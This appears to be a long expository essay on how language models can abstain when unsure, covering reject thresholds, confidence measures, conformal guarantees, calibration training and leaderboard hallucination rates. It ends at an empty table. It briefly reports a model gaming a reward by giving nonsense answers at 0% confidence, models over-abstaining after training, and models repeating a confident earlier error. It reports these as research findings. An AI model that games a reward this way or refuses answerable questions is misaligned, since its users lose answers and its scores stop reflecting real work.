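C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose a wrong classification costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the system's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing costs 1 − p on average. Guessing is therefore cheaper than rejecting when

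p > 1 − c

This is equivalent to the answer threshold t. If c = 1/(1 + L), then 1 − c = L/(1 + L), so an error penalty of L = 3 corresponds to a rejection cost of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.75.

As with an error penalty, the system's decision depends only on whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), where the rejection cost is 0.2, the system makes the same decision at a confidence of 0.88 as at 0.96.

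Estimates that fall on the wrong side of the threshold cause harm. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different categories. An assistant that is overconfident about birthdays but not about capital cities might need a stricter threshold for birthdays.

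The option of handing over also changes the threshold. An abstention that costs the user time lowers it, but a hand-over worth h points, because staff will probably solve the problem, raises it. Answering is then better only when

p > (L + h)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and h = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875. An assistant that can pass questions to good staff should therefore answer fewer itself.

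### Coverage and selective risk

When a system withholds more answers, the ones it still gives are usually more reliable. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions and its confidence is accurate. It is 95% sure of 400 answers, 80% sure of 300, 50% sure of 200 and 20% sure of 100. The table shows what happens as the confidence threshold for answering rises.

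| Lowest confidence answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (answers everything) | 740 | 260 | 100% | 26.0% | 480 | −40 | −1,600 |
| 50% | 720 | 180 | 90% | 20.0% | 540 | 180 | −900 |
| 80% | 620 | 80 | 70% | 11.4% | 540 | 380 | −100 |
| 95% | 380 | 20 | 40% | 5.0% | 360 | 320 | 200 |

The third row shows the results for a threshold of 0.75. The assistant withholds 300 answers, 120 of which would have been right, but its score at L = 3 still rises from −40 to 380. At L = 9, only the answers with 95% confidence are worth giving.

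A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here, risk falls from 26% at full coverage to 5% at 40% coverage. If the confidence estimates contained no information, the assistant would withhold answers at random and the curve would stay flat at 26%. With perfect estimates, the assistant could give all 740 right answers and no wrong ones.

Chow's abstract says that the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone. In the example, the 80 errors in the third row are 5% of 400 plus 20% of 300, so they can be counted without marking the answers. But this works only if the confidence is accurate. If answers with 80% confidence were right only 60% of the time, there would be 140 errors.

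*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared abstention based on confidence estimates with random abstention in six language models that judge whether content is harmful. All six had a lower error rate when they judged only the half of the items they were most confident about than when they judged a random half. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 46.4% to 33.2%, so a weak model can still be unreliable on the items it is most confident about.

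Someone who can't quantify the harm of an error can choose a maximum error rate instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a way to do this for image classifiers. The method ranks a sample of labelled images by the classifier's confidence, then searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate below the target. Because the error rate in the sample can be low by chance, the method uses a statistical upper limit on the true rate.

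On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the network misclassified about 6.5% of the pictures when it had to label all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it labelled 79% of the test pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the method covered almost 60% of the images and could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses for no more than 2% of them. The confidence scores only had to rank the pictures well, even if they weren't true probabilities.

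### Estimating confidence in a written answer

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can state the same fact in many ways. Its word probabilities therefore combine uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Researchers have tried several methods to address this and often compare them by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

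Word probabilities take almost no extra computation, but they work poorly on long answers because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues tested them on Google's Gemini Pro in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). On TriviaQA, a quiz with short answers, word probabilities did about as well as comparing several answers, but they did considerably worse on a dataset that included long answers.

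Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage may reveal little. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models that handle both images and text. In 9.6% of replies, there was no readable rating. In 80.7% of the rest, the model stated the maximum confidence, whether it was right or wrong. Larger models had the same problems. The average AUROC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

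Engineers can get better results from a similar question by showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it gives to the word "True". This method, called P(True), raised the average AUROC to 0.71 in the same tests. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that having a model check its own answer isn't always better than using word probabilities.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model for a confidence rating several times gave a steadier signal than asking once. Translating hedges such as "probably" into numbers worked relatively badly.

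Another approach checks whether the model's answers agree instead of relying on what it reports about itself, as in the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues applied to SimpleQA. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues generated one main answer and ten others, then had the model judge how many of the others matched the main one. More matches meant higher confidence.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned agreement into a measure of how widely the meanings vary. Their system generates ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, a simple version of the measure is

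semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0. If the ten answers split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, the score is about 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 2.30. The system abstains when the score is too high.

In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for a measure that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True). Grouping answers by meaning sometimes caused false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the system treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

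A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, based on the model's internal activity as it processes the question. To train the probe, engineers collect questions that the model has answered and mark each answer right or wrong. The probe adds very little computation to each reply, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which providers have and their customers usually don't.

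Probes and semantic entropy detect partly different errors. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues compared the two methods on TriviaQA in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026).

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

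Neither method was best for every model, and combining them generally worked better than using semantic entropy alone. A provider would therefore have to test the methods on its own model and questions.

The choice of confidence measure can greatly affect how many correct answers are withheld. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sets of factual questions. At the same coverage, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when using word probabilities and 85% when using semantic entropy, so semantic entropy led to fewer correct answers being withheld.

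### Leaving the decision to the model

A provider could skip the filter and tell the model to abstain when unsure. This would work well if models based the decision on their confidence and used a sensible threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) that four models use their confidence but can apply thresholds far from the ones they are given.

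In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions that had been turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. It got 63.7% right when it had to choose an option. When it could also abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. It abstained more often when its earlier confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

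But by declining to answer, GPT-4o gave up more right answers than wrong ones, 337 versus 229 per 1,000 questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It got 300 right, compared with about 276 if it had picked the same number of questions to answer at random. It was probably too cautious because it was told that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one. In a preliminary test, its word probabilities had separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90, so a program that applied a fixed threshold to those probabilities would probably have chosen which questions to answer better than the model did.

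To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They identified a pattern that distinguished its high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that pattern as the model worked. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when they pushed hardest towards high confidence.

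In the last part of the study, the instructions stated a confidence threshold for answering. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and the threshold was about 46%, it should have answered, but it was equally likely to abstain. Gemma barely abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instructions and used the one that worked best. Moon found a similar sensitivity to wording in smaller models. Using separate software to apply the threshold avoids this problem because the software makes the same comparison every time.

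Developers can also train a model to decide for itself whether to answer, but this makes coverage harder to adjust. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a reward in between. They trained versions with three different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than five percentage points between the versions.

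They then trained the same models only for accuracy, penalising abstentions as heavily as errors, and added a probe and a threshold afterwards. At the same coverage as TruthRL, this approach had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. The accuracy-trained versions of the other two models were slightly worse on average.

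Even a rough tie matters for the argument about benchmarks, because marking by accuracy favours a model that guesses, but a provider can sell that model with a filter that removes its worst guesses. A buyer can then learn little from the bare model's benchmark score about how often the finished product will guess. Training and filtering aren't fully independent, however. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after the training.

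### Guaranteeing an error rate

A threshold that worked on past questions may let through too many errors on new ones. Conformal abstention corrects for this with a set of calibration questions, whose right answers are known. If there are n of them and the provider wants an error limit of α, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

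With 999 calibration questions and a 5% limit, the threshold must leave at most 49 wrong answers. The method then guarantees that a new question has at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer, averaged over possible random draws of the calibration set. The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. It doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate.

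This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answered only a tenth of its questions could therefore meet a 5% limit even if half its answers were wrong.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the accuracy of the answers given is more useful, since a user can already see whether the system answered. Their method bounds it with Bayes' rule:

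accuracy of answers given = (share of right answers kept × accuracy on all questions)/coverage

In the 1,000-question example, a threshold of 0.75 keeps 620 of the 740 right answers, or 83.8%. Multiplying this by the model's overall accuracy of 74% and dividing by the 70% of questions it answers gives an accuracy of 88.6% on those questions, or 620 out of 700. The bound treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as exact, so it can be somewhat off when there are few of them. In tests on six datasets, the method's answers were right 75% of the time on average.

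No choice of threshold can rescue a model that is wrong too often to be useful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of questions on which a system must abstain to bring its error rate down from μ to α:

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

The assistant in the example is wrong 26% of the time. To lower its error rate to 10%, it would have to abstain on at least 17.8% of questions, and that minimum assumes it withholds only wrong answers. With its actual confidence levels, it would have to abstain on 40%, giving all 400 of its most confident answers and 200 of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Better confidence estimates could close this gap, but abstaining on less than 17.8% would require a more accurate model. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions that five open models got wrong about 80% of the time on average, Kotte's minimum abstention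 rate for a 10% error rate was 78.2%.

### Errors that get past the threshold

Like the two-answer check, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. If a misconception is common in the training data, all ten answers may contain it, which would make the score zero. Phillips and colleagues found many such answers when they tested Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA.

Confident errors matter most to the customers who want the fewest errors. Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, setting thresholds to meet strict error targets. With semantic entropy and similar measures, the actual error rate stayed well above the target because raising the threshold didn't remove the confident errors. Adding a probe brought the error rate much closer to the target. The probe was less useful on the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder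 to calibrate.

A threshold can also fail when the questions change, because the calibration questions no longer resemble the new ones. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 combinations, all with models whose overall error rate exceeded the target. With the thresholds applied, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold along the way didn't prevent this. Kotte also tested a monitor that is given the right answer to every question, including those the system doesn't answer. It correctly certified none of the 16. But a consumer assistant's provider seldom learns the right answers, and users' questions change with the news.

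Probes have a similar weakness. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a probe-like classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, while semantic entropy needed no training examples.

Selective prediction is also harder to apply to long answers, because one reply can contain many claims. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. A system that withheld every biography that probably contained an error would withhold most biographies, along with the many true claims in them.

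Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by checking each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Measuring disagreement between the answers detected false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. An assistant could use this method to remove a doubtful date and keep the rest of a biography, but it would have to generate several extra answers for every claim.

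Sampling can take a lot of computation for short answers too. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, though Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduced this by comparing each extra answer only with the main one. They also point out that some systems already generate several answers and pick the best, so generating the extra answers adds no computation for those systems.

### Thresholds in products

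Selective prediction lets a provider make its assistant abstain but doesn't give the provider a reason to do so. In the earlier payoff model, a provider that lost a little from each abstention and whose customers noticed half of all errors would set the threshold at 0.40, although its users wanted 0.75. On the 1,000 questions, the assistant would then give 200 more answers, half of them wrong. At L = 3, the users' score would fall from 380 to 180.

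Buyers could detect this if they knew a product's coverage and selective risk, but these figures can be hard to find. Westlaw, LexisNexis and newer companies such as Harvey sell conversational research tools to lawyers. *There is no free benchmark* reports that little public information exists on how often such tools hallucinate, decline to answer or fail to help, or on how this varies between areas of law. Academics have begun to test them, but the products change quickly. The paper also warns that an accurate tool may be of little value if lawyers spend too long second-guessing it. A lower error rate would therefore help only if lawyers knew about it and checked less as a result.

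Customer service agents can hand questions to staff for reasons other than uncertainty. If a client's rule sends every refund request to staff, Fin hands those over no matter how likely it is to answer correctly. Counting hand-overs therefore can't show whether an agent is using a confidence threshold. A client could find out by having staff review the agent's draft answers to the questions it handed over, to see whether they were wrong more often than the answers it gave.

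Selective prediction suits medicine because a clinician can take the doubtful cases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work, and describes systems that search approved sources and decline to answer when they find no evidence. These are proposals, so they don't show how clinicians or patients would respond. If a hospital used the assistant from the example with a threshold of 0.75, clinicians would receive 300 of every 1,000 questions, and 80 wrong answers would go out without review. The hospital would also have to check a sample of the answers that passed, because clinicians would otherwise never see the most confident errors.

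## Training models to be calibrated

Developers can train a model to abstain when it should or to state an accurate chance of being right, whereas selective prediction leaves the model unchanged and withholds its doubtful answers. Experiments with such training also help determine whether a marking scheme causes guessing, a question Kalai and colleagues couldn't settle by testing finished models.

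### What a reward for correctness teaches

Developers use a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train many current models to reason. The model tries a question to which the developer has the answer, and a program scores the reply. Usually, a right answer earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, as on most benchmarks.

One popular procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write several replies to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The table shows the results for a group of one right reply, five wrong replies and two abstentions, both under the usual reward and under one that also deducts a point for a wrong answer.

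| Reply | Usual reward | Result | Reward with a penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

Under the usual reward, one correct guess among eight replies is enough to make abstaining less likely. If none is correct, all eight earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. This reward can therefore never make abstaining more likely. With the penalty for wrong answers, an abstention earns more than the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

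*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. (Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a filter. Its first author is not the Wei of SimpleQA.) One copy of the model was trained with a reward that treated abstentions as errors, and another with a reward that gave them zero. Both then answered CRAG, a set of factual questions, from memory.

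| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Abstaining counted as an error | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining counted as zero | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

The two copies were trained identically except for the reward for abstaining, so that reward must have caused the gap between them. The argument about benchmarks had no such experiment to support it. However, this experiment used a small model, and a training reward affects a model much more directly than a leaderboard does.

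Larger models show a similar pattern. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating its weight. The researchers compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the models they were built from. The fine-tuned models did better on reasoning tasks but abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. Given more room to reason, one of them became more accurate but abstained no more often than before, and sometimes less.

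Fine-tuning for reasoning can change many things besides the reward, so comparing stages of one model's training is more informative. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published a copy after each stage. Training on sample replies and then on preferences improved abstention in most categories, but the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced it. Preference training evidently doesn't always stop a model from admitting ignorance, despite the bias researchers have found in reward models.

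The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal ability to recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, part of the problem is getting models to act on uncertainty they already detect. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

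### Adding questions that have no answer

The simplest remedy is to put unanswerable questions into the training set and reward the model for declining them. For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition maths problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a fact needed to solve them. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that 87% of the changes had worked. The team replaced 10% of the training questions with these altered problems and added an instruction to every question telling the model being trained to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

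The table shows results for one of their four models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before any of this training, the model declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems.

| | Usual training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Right on GSM8K (school maths) | 90% | 85% |
| Right on MATH-500 (harder maths) | 72% | 72% |
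| Right on AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 57% | 50% |

The model was trained only on maths, so Shi and colleagues took its result on factual questions as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. This evidence is weak because their factual test consisted entirely of unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. They tested answerable questions only in maths.

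The reward also doesn't do what the claim requires. On a problem that has an answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both still earn 0. If the model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at u and its chance of solving it at p, declining earns u on average and answering earns p. So when a problem is clearly answerable, any guess that might be right earns more on average than declining. This teaches a model to spot unanswerable questions, which is useful, but not to admit when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one, such as the birthday of an obscure researcher.

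The share of unanswerable problems in the training data also matters. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed at 10% and needed 30% to learn to decline. At 50%, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

### A reward with three values

TruthRL's reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The error penalty L is therefore 1, so the average reward is the net score. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the chance of being right, is above 0.5.

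Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding or penalising abstention. If an abstention earns *a* points, answering is better when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, did on CRAG under four values of *a*, this time with documents to answer from. The last two columns give scores in points per 100 questions.

| Reward for abstaining (a) | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
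|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

A developer that compared these models by accuracy would choose the one that never abstains, which answers 3.7 more questions per 100 correctly than the model trained with a = 0 but also answers 20.1 more incorrectly.

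Wei and colleagues say that rewarding abstention makes the model abstain too much. That is true at L = 1, the penalty they used to judge it. But a user who loses three points for each wrong answer would want a threshold of 0.75, which is what a = 0.5 sets. For that user, the model trained with a = 0.5 is the best of the five and the only one that scores better than a program that always says "I don't know". Changing the reward from a = −0.5 to a = 0.5 moved coverage by about 18 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues usually saw changes of five points or less when they varied it. How well a developer can steer a model this way seems to depend on the model and the data.

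Training can make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model on sample replies instead of rewards. They had the model try each training question 256 times, and if it never answered correctly, they used "I don't know" as the reply to learn. On GSM8K, the resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with TruthRL answered 84.6% correctly and 12.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.7%.

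That is fairly good evidence of transfer, because the training used CRAG's factual questions and no maths. TruthRL also cut wrong answers on three other sets of factual questions. On the hardest of these, MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, the model still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

R-Tuning may fail partly because its labels go out of date. During training, the model may become able to answer a question it couldn't answer before, but the sample reply is still "I don't know". A reward instead depends on what the model can do at the time. Wei and colleagues found that adding the same fixed labels to their three-way reward made the results on CRAG slightly worse.

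### Paying for an honest percentage

A three-way reward teaches one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with its confidence, so that the threshold can come later. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

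y − (q − y)²

The second part is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

As under the Brier rule alone, the model does best by reporting q = p, which earns it p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it can choose between an answer with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, and it reports its confidence honestly, the first earns 0.49 on average and the second 0.09. Claiming certainty about the first would reduce its average reward to 0.40.

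Without the bonus for correct answers, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it, because the Brier penalty would be zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Even with the bonus for correct answers, a logarithmic penalty can make a nonsense answer at 0% confidence score better than an honest attempt. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is below zero for any p between 0 and about 0.65, while nonsense at 0% earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a model saw up to five draws from a set of options and had to predict the next. The model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence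 nearly every time under the logarithmic rule, but made real predictions under the Brier rule and was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic rule didn't fall into this behavior, though it was slightly less accurate, so the flaw may seldom matter in practice.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to give the model reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The last two columns of the table show averages for six datasets that weren't used in training.

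| | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, calibration error | Others, right | Others, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model trained only for correctness assigned near-certainty to almost every answer, so its calibration error on HotpotQA equaled the share of questions it got wrong.

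RLCR's calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. Its calibration error was 6 points on TriviaQA but 34 on SimpleQA, where the model was right about 12% of the time. The model trained for correctness did much worse on SimpleQA, with an error of 88 points. The gains also vary between models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR only reduced the error on HotpotQA from 36 points to 23.

One reason may be that a model can learn only from the confidence levels it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about RLCR and similar methods. If a model writes "95%" or more in every practice reply, training can't reward it for writing "40%".

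RLCR doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know", because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.01, which is above zero. The provider still has to set a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. But RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point, so a provider worried about benchmark scores would lose little by using it.

### Betting on an answer already given

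*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of deliberate nonsense by holding the answer fixed. The model first answers a question, then rates its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Only the rating earns a reward, under the logarithmic rule, so the model can't gain by changing its answer. Because the rule's penalty for a confident error has no limit, the researchers slightly raised ratings of 0 and slightly lowered ratings of 10 before scoring them.

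Training Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA cut its calibration error from 35 points to 2, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A trained probe did about as well on calibration but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.82.

The results on new subjects were mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 45 points to 11, compared with 21 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA it didn't improve (28 points before and 29 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, which means the model got somewhat better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones even though the percentages it gave were no more accurate. A provider could correct for that by refitting the threshold on questions of the new kind, if it had the right answers to them.

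Training a model to rate its own confidence also saves the provider from paying to compare several answers to every question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained each model in seven days on a single graphics processor. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters. Training the much larger models that companies sell would cost far more, but the provider would pay for it only once.

### Following a threshold set by someone else

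A model trained with a fixed penalty has one threshold, so a customer who needs a different threshold needs a different model. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train one model that accepts a confidence target as part of the request. It reports fine control over the target, competitive calibration and little loss of general ability. If these results hold in large models, the method would produce models that abstain more when the question states a higher threshold, as open rubrics assume they do.

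*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested the same goal more sceptically. It compared several kinds of reinforcement learning with a separate program trained to select answers, using two thresholds that hadn't appeared in training. The selector showed the clearest gain. On TriviaQA, it answered more questions than a calibrated filter did and got a smaller share of its answers wrong. The paper does not claim reliable abstention across datasets.

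Training can also make an abstention more useful. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for declining an unanswerable question and correctly stating what information is missing. Their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still performed well on answerable ones. Someone who learns which fact is missing can go and find it, so this approach might reduce the dislike of abstentions that Nahar and colleagues measured, though nobody has yet tested that on users.

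### Abstention that depends on the wording

However a developer trains a model, users will phrase questions in ways the training didn't cover. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied how much phrasing matters when a conversation already contains a mistake. They gave four open models difficult research questions, kept the wrong answers, and put each one back into the conversation before asking again. In one version the assistant had stated the wrong answer flatly, and in another the user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

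In part of the study, the models received passages that were probably on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, a situation that usually calls for abstaining. The passages were the same in every version.

| Model | Abstained, all versions together | Change after a confident earlier answer | Change when the user insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | −31.9 points | −1.5 points |
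| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | | +21.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | −6.7 points | +41.3 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.6% | near zero | near zero |

Gemma had abstained on 383 of these questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When the conversation contained a confident wrong answer, it repeated the error on 160 of them. The evidence hadn't changed, so Gemma was no more likely to be right, and a well-calibrated model should have kept abstaining.

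The rise in abstentions under an insistent user is harder to interpret. A model that can't confirm a claim may say so, and Pagadala and colleagues counted such replies as abstentions. They acknowledge that the request to confirm may explain the rise as well as the pressure does. They also supplied the passages themselves in this part of the study, so the figures don't describe live search.

The researchers didn't test calibration training, since they used the models as released. But Damani and colleagues saw something similar after their own training. One version of their model, trained on maths, often worked out the right answer to a question on another subject and then entered a seemingly random number as its final answer. Adding an instruction to be careful with the final answer field raised its accuracy on other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%. A developer that measures calibration with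 one prompt may therefore ship a model that behaves differently under its customers' prompts.

### What released models do

The experiments above used models with at most 9 billion parameters, apart from *AbstentionBench* and the study of search agents. For the products that companies sell, the best public evidence comes from a leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It reports accuracy, the net score, and a "hallucination rate" with an unusual definition:

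wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to those instead of abstaining. This can differ greatly from the error rate a user sees. A model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong answers and 5 abstentions has a rate of 50%, and so does a model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 30 abstentions.

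In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%. This means it gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, or about 37, so its net score was 57 − 37 = 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26. By 1 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table compares three of these models, and any figures that weren't published are calculated from those that were, then rounded.

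| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
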